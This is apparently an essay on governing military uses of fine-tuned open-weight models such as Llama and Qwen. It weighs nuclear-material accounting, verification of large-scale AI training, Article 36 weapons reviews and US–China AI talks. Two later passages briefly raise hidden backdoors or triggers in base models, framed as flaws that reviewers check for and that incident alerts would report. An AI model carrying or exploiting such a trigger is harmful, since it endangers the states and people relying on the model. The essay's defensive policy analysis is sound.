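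The word "derived" matters because a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. An atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. That plutonium did not exist when the uranium left Australia, but the same obligation applies to it.

Australia accepts the same principle for material it imports. *Output 1.3*, a report by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, explains that foreign obligations also cover material produced using imported material. Its example is the fuel and target plates for the Opal research reactor.

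Nobody can follow individual atoms through a plant that mixes uranium from several countries, so governments use two accounting principles. Under equivalence, when Australian material can no longer be told apart in a mixture, the operator labels an equal quantity of the same substance as Australian. The substitute must be of at least the same quality, so an operator cannot free enriched uranium for other uses by moving the label to depleted uranium. Under proportionality, the same share of a process's output is counted as Australian as the share of its input that was Australian. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, where depositors expect the right balance but not the same notes and coins.

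Suppose an enrichment plant mixes 100 tonnes of Australian natural uranium with 300 tonnes from elsewhere. A quarter of the enriched product and a quarter of the leftover depleted uranium are then Australian for legal purposes. If fuel made from the product later yields 400 kilograms of plutonium, the obligation covers 100 kilograms of it.

Australian officials rely on yearly reports from their treaty partners to account for that plutonium, rather than going abroad to count it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material under the agency's own agreements with each country. A hostile campaign page, *Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office*, says the office refuses to publish plutonium stocks by country or the size of accounting discrepancies. If so, the public must take much of this system on trust, even though inspectors can weigh the material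 it covers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear precedent shows that a duty attached to a material can extend to products made from it, even when nobody can physically trace the original. China has accepted such duties for Australian uranium under an agreement in force since 2007, so it does not object in principle to a peaceful-use condition that also covers derived products.

This accounting works by comparing totals, though, so it depends on material that can't be copied. If 100 tonnes arrive and only 90 are on the books, somebody has to explain the other ten. When an army copies a file of model weights, the original remains and no shortage appears.

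Proportionality also has no clear meaning for a model. If a builder averages the weights of Llama and Qwen in equal parts, the result could be counted as half Llama. But nobody can run half of a merged model in the way that a nuclear operator can set aside a quarter of its plutonium for peaceful use. A duty therefore has to cover the whole model or none of it, which reopens the argument over thresholds.

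Uranium suppliers also have more leverage than developers of open-weight models. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and a supplier can refuse to sell to a buyer who breaks the rules. An army can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely. It needs a newer base model from time to time, but a developer cannot withhold the next open release from one army without withholding it from everyone.

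The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) tracks Australia's uranium exports through 25 bilateral agreements, which foreign governments signed in return for access to the uranium. No government has had to sign anything to get Llama or Qwen, so a developer's country has little to offer in exchange for a foreign government's promise about derivatives.

### Watching computers instead of ancestry

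In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose ways to verify rules on large-scale AI development and use without tracing a model's ancestry. By large-scale, they mean work that takes thousands of advanced chips. Of their six layers of checks, one relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Inspectors might tap the network between chips, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

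These checks have advantages over tracing a model's descent. A large data centre is harder to hide than a model file. The checks also do not depend on which base model a state used, so they would cover a model that China trained from scratch, which no provenance test or inherited duty would reach. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeated one might still be caught by another. But as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent.

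The main objection is that a system designed to detect training on thousands of chips would miss fine-tuning, which takes far less computing. A modern data-centre chip can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, a single chip would finish one pass over ChatBIT's records, estimated earlier at 3.9 × 10^18 operations, in less than three hours. EdgeRunner 20B's training would take an ordinary eight-chip server about three and a half days.

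Supporters can reasonably reply that most of a derivative's general ability comes from its base model, and that training a strong base model takes a large data centre. If the aim is to limit the most dangerous abilities, inspectors can concentrate on that stage. Supporters can also point out that some retraining is large enough to detect, as it probably was for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Heavy use may be visible too, since a command that runs a large model for thousands of staff needs many chips.

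The first reply works only if states act before anyone publishes the base model, because an army that starts from a published model skips the stage that inspectors watch. Verifying data centres could support an agreement about which models to release, but it would reveal almost nothing about what armies do with models already available. The second reply does not cover small models that run on a laptop or a drone.

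### Reviewing the weapon, whatever its origin

Many lawyers would start with an existing duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, whether its software is derived from Llama or Qwen or built from scratch.

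China is one of more than 170 parties to the protocol, so Article 36 applies directly to the PLA, as no licence or export rule can. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

A review also examines the derivative itself, because the reviewers work for the state that owns it and can test it directly. A state that takes the duty seriously should repeat the review after a significant fine-tune.

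It is less clear which models count. Software that picks targets for a missile is part of a weapon. A chatbot that summarises journal articles for an analyst probably is not, even if a commander later relies on the summary. Many known derivatives, including ChatBIT, are more like the second example, and a state could classify most of its models that way.

Secrecy is the more serious problem. Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review or even to say that it has held one, so a state could approve everything it reviews without anyone outside finding out. Relatively few countries are known to have a regular review procedure.

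Defenders of the duty can answer that secret legal advice still restrains armies that want to obey the law, and that a state can publish its review method without its results. Britain, for instance, has publicly described its review process. This answer is reasonable for countries whose military lawyers can stop a project, but the duty has little practical effect where they can't.

Under this approach, a system's ancestry is still useful information for its owner, though it is not the basis of the duty. A reviewer who knows that the system descends from a model with a known backdoor or weakness can start by checking for that flaw.

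### US–China and UN talks in December 2026

Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. The first session was held during trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the two governments formally established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

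Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

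Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

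Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at others only to "major" actions and operations. The narrower version would exclude an individual drone strike. Even the broader one would hardly affect a derivative like ChatBIT, which gives its answers to a human anyway. The understanding, which one side's treasury secretary described on television, also falls short of a treaty.

The two governments' statements on the dialogue and the incident channel, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention open weights, and neither does Bessent's account of the military understanding. Distillation is the form of model derivation that has caused friction, and AsiaOne called it a major flashpoint ahead of the talks. Washington has also threatened to act outside the talks. Lawfare reports that Bessent described sanctions as "on the table" in the dispute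 over Chinese open models, while more than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned against broad restrictions. Sanctions could hurt a Chinese developer, but they would not remove any files the PLA already holds.

The UN has moved more slowly. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, and a follow-up a year later arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The resolutions are not binding and set no rule for open weights. A separate expert group under the UN's convention on conventional weapons has spent years on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. An intelligence chatbot would fall outside that group's subject.

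The REAIM summits on responsible military AI run alongside the UN's work. RSIS proposes using them to develop shared rules on open models, with early warning of suspicious military uses and voluntary disclosure by states. The United States and China matter most for this problem, but neither signed the closing declaration at the February 2026 summit in Spain, so the proposal would require both to change their positions.

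### What a workable agreement would need

A ban on military derivatives is unrealistic. Both governments want such models, neither could verify the other's compliance, and each could switch to a model it had trained itself. An agreement would have a better chance if it governed what armies do with their models and used a model's ancestry only where that helps the model's owner.

An agreement would need to define the models it covers by their use, such as selecting targets or running cyber operations, because a compute threshold would miss nearly every fine-tune. Each state would have to test its own finished models, including those it had only retrained, and make a named official responsible for the result. The two sides could compare testing methods without exchanging weights. Bessent says the dialogue will do something similar for models before release.

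Each state would also need to keep a bill of materials for every covered model, including the base file's hash and the test results. It could give the other side only a hash of that record, with random text added so that nobody could guess the contents. If an accident led to an inquiry, the state could open the record, and the other side could use the hash to check whether it had been altered. The hash would not show that the record was accurate to begin with. To check that, inspectors would need access to at least part of the weights, which states would probably allow only after a serious incident, since no army will agree to routine visits.

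The incident channel may be the easiest place to start. If an American laboratory found a hidden trigger in a popular Qwen model, an alert with the file's hash would let the PLA search its own records and withdraw the affected derivatives without telling Washington which systems they were. The United States would benefit from such alerts too, because American companies also build on Qwen.

Intelligence agencies would object that a flaw in an enemy's model is more valuable if the enemy doesn't know about it. They already make this argument about ordinary software flaws, and governments sometimes disclose those anyway when their own systems are exposed. An agreement could limit alerts to flaws that might set off an attack by accident, which both sides would want fixed. Other countries' armies could receive the alerts too, since many will build on the same American and Chinese models.
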